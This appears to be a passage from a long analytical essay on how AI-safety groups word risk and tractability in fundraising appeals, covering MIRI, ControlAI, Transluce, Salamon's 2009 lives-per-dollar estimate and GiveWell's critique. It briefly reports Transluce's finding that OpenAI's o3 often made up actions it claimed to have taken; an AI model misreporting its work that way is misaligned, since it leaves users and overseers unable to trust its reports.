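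The warm glow seems to fall because people feel bad rather than because they judge their help to be less effective. Unpleasant pictures that had nothing to do with the children, including one of a shark, reduced it about as much as the children who couldn't be helped. The students in Gothenburg also gave fairly similar estimates of how likely their donation was to make a real difference, whichever letter they had read.

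So a long account of everything that could go wrong with AI might make giving less pleasant, even for a reader who accepts that the project would help. Two correct descriptions of the same grant can also give donors very different ideas of how much it would achieve. The Alder Lab's 0.2 percentage points sound like almost nothing, but if every catastrophe killed everyone, they would amount to about 16 million lives saved on average.

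### From students and small donors to alignment funders

None of these experiments recruited people who fund AI alignment or used a message about AI. The general findings are a reasonable first guess for small donors answering a public appeal, with the large difference that these donors can do very little to protect themselves. Health campaigns ask people to protect themselves, and charity letters ask them to help others. An alignment appeal does both, since the donor would be caught in the same catastrophe as everyone else. But while a smoker can greatly reduce their own risk by quitting, a $100 donor reduces theirs by about one in ten million, at the Alder Lab's rate of 0.2 percentage points for $2 million. Fear for oneself is therefore a poor reason to give $100, however good the project is, and an appeal that relies on it risks provoking the denial that Witte described.

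The findings are a weaker guide to how wealthy donors behave. In Karlan and Wood's study, the larger donors were the ones who responded to evidence, as expected, but "larger" meant $100 or more, and the Alder Lab's $2 million is 20,000 times that. An average over thousands of people is also of little use to an applicant in a field that depends so heavily on Coefficient. If the grantmaker who reads the proposal dislikes speculative projects, it hardly matters what most donors would think.

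Professional grantmakers should be less prone to some of these effects. A grantmaker at Coefficient is spending money that will go to some good cause anyway, much as in the case where Exley's students discounted a 5% risk by 8% instead of 32%. An Anthropic employee who has already pledged shares to charity is in much the same position, but one who is still deciding whether to pledge is not. Grantmakers also compare many proposals, which should make them pay more attention to the size of a benefit and less to the share of the problem it solves. Experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the unhelped children still reduced the warm glow people felt even when the same people rated every version in turn.

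People who build numerical estimates, as Tallinn and the advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund do, may well be less swayed by a sad story. But a bad mood or a frightening introduction could still affect the inputs they choose, even if their arithmetic is correct. These experiments didn't test whether making numerical estimates prevents this.

An alignment group could test its own small donors by sending two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen halves of its mailing list. If both versions gave the same odds that the group's project would succeed, but one gave the field a 30% chance of solving alignment and the other 80%, the difference in donations would show whether optimism about the field makes people feel less needed. To avoid lying to half its supporters, the group would have to believe that both figures were defensible. It would also have to send each version to about 8,000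 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of readers who give. The experiment wouldn't work with the funders who supply most of the money, because there are too few of them.

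## Wording the two claims together

Alignment groups usually ask for money without giving odds, although ControlAI, an advocacy group, led its 2026 appeal with numbers. Some groups say that disaster is the default outcome but can be prevented. Others warn that time is running out, point to an approach that hardly anyone is trying, or list what they have already achieved. A few describe the problem as hard enough to need work but not so hard that the work would be wasted. A donor can judge how much one of these wordings commits a group to by asking what would have to happen for it to turn out false.

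### Lethal by default

MIRI used the first wording in its December 2025 appeal: "The default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless". The first half rests on the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's techniques and understanding. The second half rests on the fact that nobody has built it yet, so people can still prevent it.

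The risk claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and the tractability claim is about whether anyone does. Separating them removes much of the tension between them. If alignment is harder, a group that wants governments to halt development has a stronger case for its plan, unlike a research lab, and governments are no less likely to agree to it. MIRI can therefore say how bad it believes the danger is without undermining the case for its own work.

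But donors still need to know how likely a halt is, and MIRI left that out. "Can yet be prevented" means only that prevention is possible, so someone could sign the sentence whether they put the chance of a lasting halt at 2% or 60%. The appeal ends with a promise to "continue fighting the good fight", which MIRI can keep whatever governments do.

MIRI's evidence of progress came mostly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, millions of people watched interviews with them, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had affected their thinking. But MIRI thought that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response. The book's success is good evidence that MIRI can get attention,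 but much weaker evidence that this attention will lead to a treaty.

MIRI set its $6 million target because it likes to hold two years of spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million, and it expected to end 2025 with $10 million. Without any donations, that $10 million would have lasted about 15 months. Donors were therefore paying for a longer reserve and for growth, and MIRI didn't yet know whether that growth would mean one or two new communications staff or many more.

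### How MIRI changed its mind about what could work

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build very capable AI without a catastrophe, though it started to scale this back in late 2020. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", which argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to fail with a little more dignity. MIRI staff explained that the title was a joke but the pessimism was real. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) treated the post as an admission of defeat and reported the estimated chance of survival as 0%.

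The post came close to withdrawing the tractability claim. It left only the idea that Yudkowsky might be wrong about something fundamental, in a way that made the problem easier, and that people who had kept doing serious work would be best placed to take advantage of this. This is a coherent reason to fund research, but it would be hard to use in a fundraising letter because nobody can describe the event that donors would be paying to prepare for. Readers disagreed about the post's effect on morale. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, while another expected it to demotivate many people.

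In the post, an imaginary questioner also proposes exaggerating how much hope there is so that Yudkowsky's side can collect resources from its supporters. Yudkowsky, whose organisation depends on donations, refuses, partly because, he argues, good people who lie lose the ability to coordinate, even with one another, when a real chance appears.

MIRI didn't need donations much at the time, though. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and a smaller research programme let it go without a fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. "Death with Dignity" is therefore evidence of what Yudkowsky would publish when MIRI was financially comfortable, and nobody knows whether a group with three months of money left would have published it. MIRI researchers also differed on the odds. In a survey about a year earlier, the five who answered put the risk anywhere from 66% to 98%.

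Hope was still scarce in 2023. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he begins his answer to people who ask for a plan with "I do not have any realistic plan". In the *Transcript* of a follow-up to a podcast interview, the host quotes a line attributed to a MIRI executive: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

The new strategy followed in January 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By the end of that year, MIRI had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI's estimate of the danger had hardly softened since 2022, but MIRI now looked to governments rather than alignment research to prevent the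 catastrophe.

The timing counts against the suspicion that MIRI rediscovered hope because it needed to raise money again. MIRI changed its strategy almost two years before the appeal, and it called off a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it already had enough money. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, since the argument was simpler and less technical, but it also worried that the donors who had paid for research would not pay for policy work. The "not hopeless" sentence comes from the book, which MIRI published before the drive began. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to rally people, so it needed some hope in it for the same reason an appeal does.

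### Where the money came from

About 350 people gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, which brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Those two donors supplied nearly four-fifths of all the money.

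The figures don't show whether "lethal, but not hopeless" works, or whether it works only on the very rich, because every donor saw both claims and MIRI had no comparison group. The drive also came three months after a bestselling book with the same message, so many donors may have made up their minds before they read the appeal.

The match was probably important too. The fund would match donations made by 31 December dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. MIRI's first count came to just over that amount, though late cheques and employer matching later raised it to $1.8 million. Donors seem to have given until the match was used up. About 71% of the money arrived on or after Christmas Day, and nearly a third on 31 December alone, when both the match and the American tax year ended. Weak cryptocurrency markets held donations down, since MIRI has received a lot from crypto-linked donors in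 boom years.

The split between old and new donors is a little more informative. MIRI had wondered whether its former supporters would still give after it moved from research to policy. Of the $1.8 million raised, 62% came from 155 returning donors, who gave an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. Some old supporters did give again, but MIRI didn't report how many did not.

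The two largest donors' reasons for giving are unknown. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising until the anonymous donor got in touch in January. Moskovitz may have been thinking about MIRI's record or the state of AI policy rather than MIRI's wording.

### When time is short

Saying that a window is closing makes a claim about risk and gives donors a reason to give now. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argued in late November that the window for slowing down AI is probably short and that more money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Gates, who used to run a grassroots group, also thinks grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety.

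This wording also creates a conflict between urgency and tractability, because the shorter the window, the less anyone can do before it shuts. Gates acknowledges that grassroots work, moving money, and turning money into impact all take time. If the window lasts six months and a new campaign needs nine to have any effect, a donation to that campaign comes too late. An author who uses this wording is therefore making a claim about how quickly the work can take effect, as well as about the danger. A group that uses it two years in a row will also have to explain why the window is still open. MIRI chose a safer form in 2025, when it wrote that the next few years "may be" an especially important window.

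Urgency doesn't bring in money by itself, either. Apart Research, a technical AI safety research nonprofit, ran into financial trouble in 2025 and published advice for other fundraisers. Apart wished it had relied less on the expectation that more money would follow as AI advanced and safety became more urgent. It had also planned its growth around the rise in its funding from 2022 to 2024, which didn't continue.

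### Appeals from technical research groups

Technical groups tend to say less about the danger. Two of them sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors can read proposals and fund them in public. Around the end of 2025, Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* set a target of $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through Manifund, to build tools that help people understand and oversee AI systems. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* sought funding to hire a third researcher for about a year at CORAL, a small group working on a mathematical theory of agents.

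Transluce called it dangerous that nobody can reliably forecast how AI systems will behave and that the public has no trusted way to check. Its examples included blackmail, flattery, self-harm and child safety, and it never mentioned extinction. Kosoy mentioned "unaligned AI agents" and "dangerous irreversible events" in passing, but gave readers who weren't already worried about AI no reason to worry. Both appeals are therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the odds of catastrophe, and people who disagree about the danger could fund the same work. But a donor who cares mainly about extinction has to work out alone how the work relates to it.

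Organisations argued for tractability in very different ways. Transluce relied on its record. More than 25 organisations had used Docent, its tool for analysing what AI agents do, and Transluce's tests of OpenAI's o3 model before release found that o3 often made up actions it claimed to have taken. Donors can check facts like these more easily than they can check whether the tools have made a catastrophe less likely, and Transluce can list its past results without claiming that they have.

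Kosoy made a much larger promise and gave readers much less to check. The theory would "ultimately" allow people to prove formally that a method of aligning AI works, under clearly stated assumptions. Success would be worth far more than another good testing tool. But "ultimately" doesn't specify a date, and Kosoy wrote little more about past work than that the team has produced much relevant research.

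Manifund asks applicants how their project is most likely to fail. Kosoy answered that the group might not find a suitable researcher, the person it hired might not be good enough, or the chosen line of research might not work out. These all concern the project's odds of success. Transluce expected most failures to look like moderate success that doesn't "move the needle", such as popular tools that never change how well people understand AI, or oversight that AI development outpaces. This is the more useful warning because it concerns how much difference the project would make. Kosoy could have similarly warned that a correct theory might arrive too late or that AI companies might ignore it. Neither applicant estimated how likely any of these failures were.

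Kosoy's proposal raised nothing on Manifund and attracted no comments, but the missing risk claim may not be the reason. CORAL had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, with money from MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British research agency ARIA, among others, and funders like these already know why someone might want a theory of agents.

Wording can matter even to experts. An anonymous grantmaker writes in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause a catastrophe "at anything like current levels of alignment theory". The grantmaker therefore wants to fund ambitious theory, such as Kosoy's agenda, and is mostly not interested in evaluations or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Most of Transluce's work falls into those two categories. This donor treats high odds of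 catastrophe as a reason to fund long shots and turn down solid work that would help only if the problem were easier.

The same grantmaker plans to find proposals by searching two application systems for the phrases "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment", and expects to read any application that uses them. Kosoy's Manifund proposal contains neither phrase. An applicant who knew about the search could add one without changing the project, a form of distortion that takes very little effort. Most of the grants will be under $50,000, so few groups would reshape their work to get one, but many might reword a paragraph.

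The "moderately hard" wording appears on the website of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research. The centre expects modern techniques to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough, but allows that practitioners may be able to adapt. This leaves room to claim both that the danger is real and that nobody has shown it is beyond fixing. On the logistic model, extra work also does the most good when a problem is moderately hard. But the centre committed itself to very little, because it didn't specify what scale would be large enough. Even if a very large model turns out to be safe, a larger one may not be. The centre's older donation page, *Donate to the ARC Theory project*, omitted the danger and described only the research question, which was how to train AI systems to report what they believe instead of what people want to hear.

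FAR.AI, another technical research group, came closer to a testable claim. Its January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, includes the aim of "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. This has a number and a date, but FAR.AI didn't define a major breakthrough and will presumably do the counting itself. Because this is an aim rather than a forecast, if FAR.AI produced only one breakthrough, it would have fallen short without having told donors anything false.

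Groups can also argue that an approach is neglected. The software company AE Studio built an earlier research agenda around this idea, describing its proposals as "definitely-neglected" but also as first-pass guesses that it might not be the best group to pursue in every case. Neglect means that a small sum could achieve a lot, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, but it may also mean that other people found a flaw in the idea. A commenter on *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* raised this objection, and its author replied that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones. Both can be true, so a donor has to find out who turned the project down and why.

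Endorsements need the same care. AI Safety Camp, which trains people to do safety research, quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calling it the "gold standard for this type of thing". Mowshowitz was comparing it with other training programmes, so the quote is of little help to a donor choosing between training and research.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) was more informative about what extra money would do. Forethought, which studies strategy for a world with superintelligence rather than technical alignment, asked for $2.4 million to continue at its current size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. In a separate post, it called itself a good bet but a "high variance" one, and admitted that its existing donors might fill some of the gap anyway. Donors can't estimate the odds of success from "high variance", but the phrase is a fair warning that the project may well achieve little.

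None of these groups described the danger nearly as strongly as MIRI did. They may believe the risk is lower, or expect their readers to know the arguments already. But they also have more to lose from a very strong risk claim, because their own research has to look capable of solving the problem.

### Giving without a feasible plan

Some donors will fund a plan without believing it will work. In 2025, Michael Dickens, who publishes yearly reviews of where to donate, put the odds of catastrophe at around 50% and saw no feasible way to lower them by much. Dickens didn't expect alignment research or moderate regulation to prevent extinction, and didn't expect a global ban on unsafe AI to happen. Dickens thinks that if humanity survives, it will mostly be through luck, but still gives to groups that work towards a ban because it seems the least bad plan.

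This is more consistent than it may sound, because a donor who has already decided to spend the money on AI risk only has to choose the best option available, even if its odds are poor. Like Cotton-Barratt, Dickens assumed in 2024 that a gift to research matters only if it pushes total spending past the cost of a solution, much as a vote counts only in a tie. Dickens's middle guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the field would spend $1 billion, but both were uncertain enough that research still had some value.

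In the resulting model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, the ratio rose above 1,000, but research was more cost-effective if the world had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens admitted choosing policy before building the model, and would have changed the model if it had given a different result.

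When Dickens compared groups in 2025, MIRI was a finalist, but Dickens's favourite for a tax-deductible gift was PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. Trust was a large part of the decision. Dickens believes that many AI safety groups have drifted into irrelevant or even harmful work, and prefers those that state loudly and credibly that misalignment is their priority. For a donor like this, a strong risk claim is also evidence of how a group will spend the money. Transluce's appeal does not mention extinction, so it would probably not reassure Dickens, however good its tools are.

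## Multiplying steps into a success figure: the 2009 calculation

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013), made an early appeal for alignment work in the closing talk at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Salamon complained that people seldom do even rough calculations before making important decisions, then did one for AI, splitting the case for alignment work into four steps and putting a probability on each. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the summit as it happened, the talk ended with a call to think "damn hard" about the stakes and to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

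### From four guesses to 7%

Salamon's four probabilities multiply together, each one assuming that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds advanced AI | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, it kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason they manage it | 30% | 7.7% |

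The slide gave the result as 7%, the estimated reduction in the chance of catastrophe due to everyone then working on the problem. The reporter for The New Atlantis guessed that it meant "a 7 percent chance of the world ending", but Salamon's inputs imply a much higher risk. Multiplying a 64% chance of AI that would kill everyone without safeguards by a 60% chance that nobody builds those safeguards gives a chance of catastrophe of about 38%. Without the work then under way, it would be about 46%.

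The 7% also looks more cautious than it is. Four guesses of 50% multiply to about 6%, so anyone who splits a hopeful story into four steps and gives each a middling probability will get a modest-looking figure. Small errors in the inputs also compound. The result would be 2.9% if each of Salamon's inputs were ten percentage points lower, and 16% if each were ten points higher.

### Eight lives for a dollar

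Seven percent of 7 billion people is 490 million lives. Salamon divided the benefit by the effort and told the audience that half a day of somebody's time would save "something like 800 lives", and that $100 would do the same. The same claim was on the slide. Other people later shortened the claim to "8 lives per dollar". At that rate, about $60 million would pay for all the work behind the 7%.

That total now looks far too small. Dividing the 490 million lives by the $5 billion that philanthropists may have given AI safety by mid-2026 would give about a tenth of a life saved per dollar. The earliest donations may have saved many more lives per dollar than the average, though, by attracting the rest.

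Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But Salamon also said that "the bargain seems robust" after talking it over with many people. Even if AI improved gradually instead of suddenly, the estimate would fall only about tenfold, and the bargain would still be extraordinary. People who later argued about the talk could therefore quote it as either a rough exercise or a confident sales pitch.

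In a written appeal from the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute (2011) offered to match donations up to $125,000, listed its recent achievements and quoted PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel calling it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". The appeal didn't include any odds or the figure of eight lives per dollar, but the figure came up when readers discussed the appeal on LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. One reader, Peter Wildeford, promised to give to the institute if the claim was true. Another thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with an answer like that was probably wrong.

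In September 2013, the blogger Alexander Kruel listed the claim as eight lives saved per dollar donated to MIRI and attributed it to Salamon. MIRI's defenders objected that Salamon had been estimating the value of work on AI risk in general. The objection was reasonable, but the mistake was easy to make because Salamon's talk had ended by asking for money for one institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI and is now at Coefficient, said that the estimate was far less robust than Salamon had claimed. Salamon agreed, and by then put the value of a donation lower than in 2009, "though still high".

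### If the last step is worth 1%

The 30% is probably the weakest of the four inputs. The table shows what happens if it is lower and everything else, including the $60 million, stays the same.

| Chance that current work is the reason | Chance that current work saves everyone | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7% | 8 | $0.13 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.7 | $0.38 |
| 1% | 0.26% | 0.27 | $3.75 |
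| 0.1% | 0.026% | 0.027 | $37.50 |

Yudkowsky reviewed the inputs in a 2013 LessWrong comment and thought 30% was arguably too low. He argued that even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would probably have had something to do with it, because hardly anyone had previously treated the problem as something a person could work on. A critic in the same discussion replied that the step counts only if everyone would die without MIRI's work and survive with it. The critic saw no reason to give that good odds for a group that hadn't shown itself impressive at anything else.

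Yudkowsky answered that the 30% was one step in the calculation, not the chance that MIRI saves the world. That is correct, since it applies only to the quarter or so of futures in which safeguards are both necessary and achievable. But the critic was right that this step has to be the chance that the organization's work makes the difference, not just that it is involved. The Alder Lab would have had something to do with its test even in the third of cases where another team would have built one anyway.

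Yudkowsky also disliked arguments that give safe AI a large chance of mattering but MIRI a tiny chance of being instrumental, calling this "a wrongheaded attempt at modesty". That may sometimes be true, but a low number in the last step can also be an honest guess that other people would have made AI safe without MIRI.

Lowering the last input to 1% still gives a cost of $3.75 per life, while charity evaluators at the time estimated that saving a life with malaria nets cost up to $1,600. The last input would have to fall to about 1 in 43,000 before the nets became cheaper per life saved. This helps explain why the bargain seemed robust to Salamon, though it is robust only because the calculation includes 7 billion lives.

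People also have very little feel for numbers like these. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a similar estimate on LessWrong, considered paying to train researchers who take safety seriously. Starting from a 10% risk from AI and a cost of about $100,000 per student per year, it calculated that each dollar would lower the risk by three parts in a billion. Its author put this at a little over two lives per dollar and was "instantly suspicious of the model". But three billionths of 7 billion people is 21, so the published figure is ten times too low. Readers won't catch the mistake by asking whether the answer is plausible, because two lives per dollar and 21 sound about equally incredible.

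### Numbers that sound reasonable

In the same comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the two 80% figures looked suspicious in their "apparent medianness", which he often saw when somebody had unconsciously tuned an argument to sound reasonable. He thought both were too low. He couldn't see why there would be a 20% chance that nobody ever builds AI, unless some other disaster came first. A 20% chance of surviving AI without safeguards seemed to him "quite an amazing bonanza to get for free".

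If he was right, the distortion made the danger look smaller. Salamon's opening talk at the same summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gives a little support for that. Salamon said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly designs ever smarter AI, "would kill us", that a controlled one could save us, and that control was "difficult but worth our attention". But in the rough transcript, Salamon later repeats the first claim as "could kill us", which is consistent with 80%.

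Yudkowsky also held unusually extreme views about AI, and someone who is 99% sure will think a colleague's sincere 80% is deliberately understated. Before he watched the video, critics had told him that it relied on a 1 in 2,000 chance of success and 7 billion lives. He suspected that, unless these were misquotes, somebody had unconsciously picked both numbers to make the lives saved per dollar sound sensible. He then found that the 1 in 2,000 figure wasn't on the slides, and that Salamon had presented the 7 billion as a lower bound that left out future generations.

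The two inputs he questioned also make little difference by themselves. Setting both to 100% raises the result from 7.7% to 12%. But someone that sure of the danger will probably also think safeguards are less likely to succeed, and lowering the 40% to 10% reduces the result to 3%.

### One in 2,000, or 7%

Before watching the video, Yudkowsky had promised to disown its argument on MIRI's behalf if it offered odds no better than 1 in 2,000, because he doesn't take on long-term projects with odds that low. He wasn't sure he agreed with the 7% he found instead, but he thought it was an ordinary reason to act, since people start internet companies on similar odds.

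The 1 in 2,000 figure came from the LessWrong discussions, where one commenter calculated that saving eight lives per dollar roughly meant that doubling the institute's budget for a year had a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. This commenter didn't find the figure obviously crazy, but wouldn't accept it for a group just because the group claimed to reduce the risk. Another commenter couldn't see how a credible estimate could be ten times lower.

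So both numbers belong to the same estimate. At eight lives per dollar, a 1 in 2,000 chance costs about $440,000, and 140 times that sum buys the full 7%. A donor who accepts one number and rejects the other needs a reason, and Yudkowsky gave one. When a large effort will either succeed or fail, each extra dollar can only slightly raise the probability of success, and he saw nothing wrong with that as long as the whole effort had a decent chance. This seems right, but the case for a small grant then depends on how much the whole field could achieve, which is even harder to estimate than the odds of one project.

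Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-founded Transluce, had given a much lower estimate in an earlier discussion of the same question. Steinhardt guessed that work on such risks could cut the total by only about 1% even with unlimited funding, and added that 1% might be a gross overestimate because people are so bad at estimating small probabilities. Steinhardt thought such guesses begin to be more reliable at 5%.

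Steinhardt also argued that a figure like eight lives per dollar should start with a low probability, so believing it takes a lot of evidence. Sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions are common, and a donor who accepts this one should be able to say how it differs from the rest. Another commenter replied that a small effort has a huge effect in many possible worlds, and that those worlds don't look so unlikely from the outside. The commenter also doubted that Steinhardt could be 97% confident that people have so little control over the future. Because there was no well-funded field in those years, neither had much evidence about what one could do.

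### Why a bigger estimate can count for less

GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that donors had also been asking GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, what a gift to the institute was worth. In 2011, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who later led what is now Coefficient, published a general objection to such calculations in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*.

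Karnofsky asked readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the older one. A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's score. That formula gives the new restaurant about 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70. A rough estimate of a charity's value should likewise be adjusted towards what charities usually achieve, and the rougher the estimate, the larger the adjustment should be.

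Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Suppose that the value of the things a person could do follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates that one action is worth X, and the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of X, the best guess at the true value is X/(X² + 1). The best guess is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10, and about 0.01 for an estimate of 100. When the error grows with the estimate in this way, raising the estimate above 1 lowers the best guess. GiveWell also worried that if donors took such estimates literally, charities would do best by announcing whichever programme had the highest estimate and disclosing nothing that might lower it.

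Critics, one of them funded by MIRI, replied that the argument depended mostly on its assumption of a bell curve. On that curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so almost no evidence could establish it. Yet a few efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than ordinary charity. If the starting assumption leaves more room for such cases, a very high estimate is discounted less.

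Karnofsky answered in 2013 that the correction was never meant to rule out charities that try to prevent human extinction. He said it was aimed at charities that make no strong case for their impact and rely on the logic of Pascal's mugging, that even a tiny chance of saving everyone is worth paying for. Yudkowsky said he opposed that logic too, partly because some efforts with middling odds would make better use of the money.

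Karnofsky thought the MIRI-funded critic would probably still disagree with him about whether MIRI had made a strong enough case. A 7% chance isn't tiny, so Salamon's calculation passes Yudkowsky's test. For Karnofsky, it also matters how reliably anyone can estimate the four inputs. Yudkowsky could call the 30% too low and a critic could call it far too high, and there was no evidence that could settle the disagreement.

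## Putting odds and a price in the headline: ControlAI in 2026

On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group ControlAI asked for money in a LessWrong post titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The money would pay for lobbying and advertising, not alignment research. The post is still the clearest case of a group using odds to raise money against AI catastrophe, because its title includes both a price and a chance of success. MIRI also wants governments to halt development, but its 2025 appeal did not include the odds of a halt.

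### What the money would buy

In the post now titled *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI has $50 million a year, which they call a "long shot". With $500 million a year, they put it at about 30%, which they call "good odds".

Their risk claim is much closer to certainty. In the comments, Amadori wrote that it is "extremely overdetermined that we all die without a global ASI ban". A donor who accepts both that claim and the 30% should expect humanity to die out even if ControlAI gets the full $500 million.

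Miotti and colleagues think a fairly small budget could work because almost nobody wants to die, so they don't expect the usual political fight between opposing sides. They say $50 million is at least ten times smaller than the budgets of campaigns on other major issues, but their own examples are roughly four to eight times as large: about $400 million on abortion in 2024, $220 million on a California ballot measure and $185 million on legalising marijuana.

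With $50 million, ControlAI would have about 18 people brief the US Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would also match its British work in every other G7 country and spend about $16 million on advertising. The advertising would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views, or at least three for each American adult. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so they would probably target a tenth of adults and reach each about thirty times.

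All this is good evidence that ControlAI could spend the money sensibly, but much weaker evidence that briefings and adverts would lead to a treaty. The 30% figure has even less support, because Miotti and colleagues admit that their simple models break down at that scale and that trying to predict the net effect would be "a fool's errand".

### Six barriers and a gut feeling

A footnote explains that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", and lists the main barriers that the authors considered:

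1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates hold up, such as the number of ad views per dollar.
3. The approach works at around $50 million a year, and ControlAI can keep raising that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the US and in two or three other major countries.
5. The governments pushing for a ban understand why they need one, and public debate doesn't get distracted or confused.
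6. The major powers, including the US and China, join a ban and try to enforce it, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter everyone else.

The footnote doesn't give a probability for any of these. If all six are equally hard, ControlAI needs a 68% chance of getting past each one to reach 10% overall, and 82% to reach 30%. At 58% each, the overall chance drops to about 4%, and at 78% each, it rises to about 23%. Hardly anybody can tell a 58% chance of keeping a good internal culture from a 68% chance, so the list is about as consistent with 4% or 23% as with 10%.

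The six barriers are not equally hard. Suppose the first, second, third and fifth each have an 85% chance of being overcome. The fourth and sixth then need about a 44% chance each to give 10% overall. For the sixth, this means a 44% chance that China either joins or is deterred once the issue has become prominent in a few other countries. That looks generous to me given the plan, which concentrates on the G7 because those are the most powerful countries ControlAI is confident it can influence democratically.

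More money would probably help with the fourth barrier, since advertising can make an issue prominent. It might make the first barrier harder to pass, because ControlAI would have to grow even faster, and it seems unlikely to do much to change minds in Beijing. If the chance of passing the last barrier stays at 44%, ControlAI needs about a 93% chance of passing each of the other five to reach 30% overall.

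### What a percentage point costs

By the published figures, each of the first ten percentage points costs $5 million in yearly budget, and each of the next twenty costs $22.5 million. A donor who believes both estimates should therefore be much more eager to help ControlAI reach $50 million than to help it grow from $50 million to $500 million.

Even the $5 million figure is uncertain. Another footnote describes the $50 million as a very rough estimate that could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million, or $3 million to $8 million per percentage point. The budget is also yearly, while the appeal refers to success "in the next few years". If a ban takes three years, it would cost $150 million, or $15 million per point. One reader asked whether the 10% was for one year or several, which the title should have made clear.

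Dividing $50 million by ten points also assumes that there would be no chance of a ban without the money. None of the six barriers covers whether ControlAI is the reason for the ban, whereas the last step of Salamon's 2009 calculation covered this question for work on AI risk. A frightening accident could make superintelligence a top-ten issue without any campaign, and MIRI and others are campaigning too. If a third of the bans in ControlAI's 10% would have happened anyway, the money adds a little under seven points, at about $7.5 million per point.

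ControlAI asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, and isn't set up to take smaller gifts. At $5 million per percentage point, $100,000 buys a 1 in 5,000 chance of a ban, but only if other donors supply the rest of the $50 million. The appeal gives no odds for a smaller budget, and estimates vary widely depending on how a donor extrapolates from the two published figures. If every tenfold increase in budget adds the same amount to the log-odds, a $5 million budget has about a 3% chance. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, any budget below about $16 million has no chance.

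A donor also has to consider that the campaign might do harm. One commenter argued that warnings about AI had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race in the same way. Amadori replied that democratic institutions spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk.

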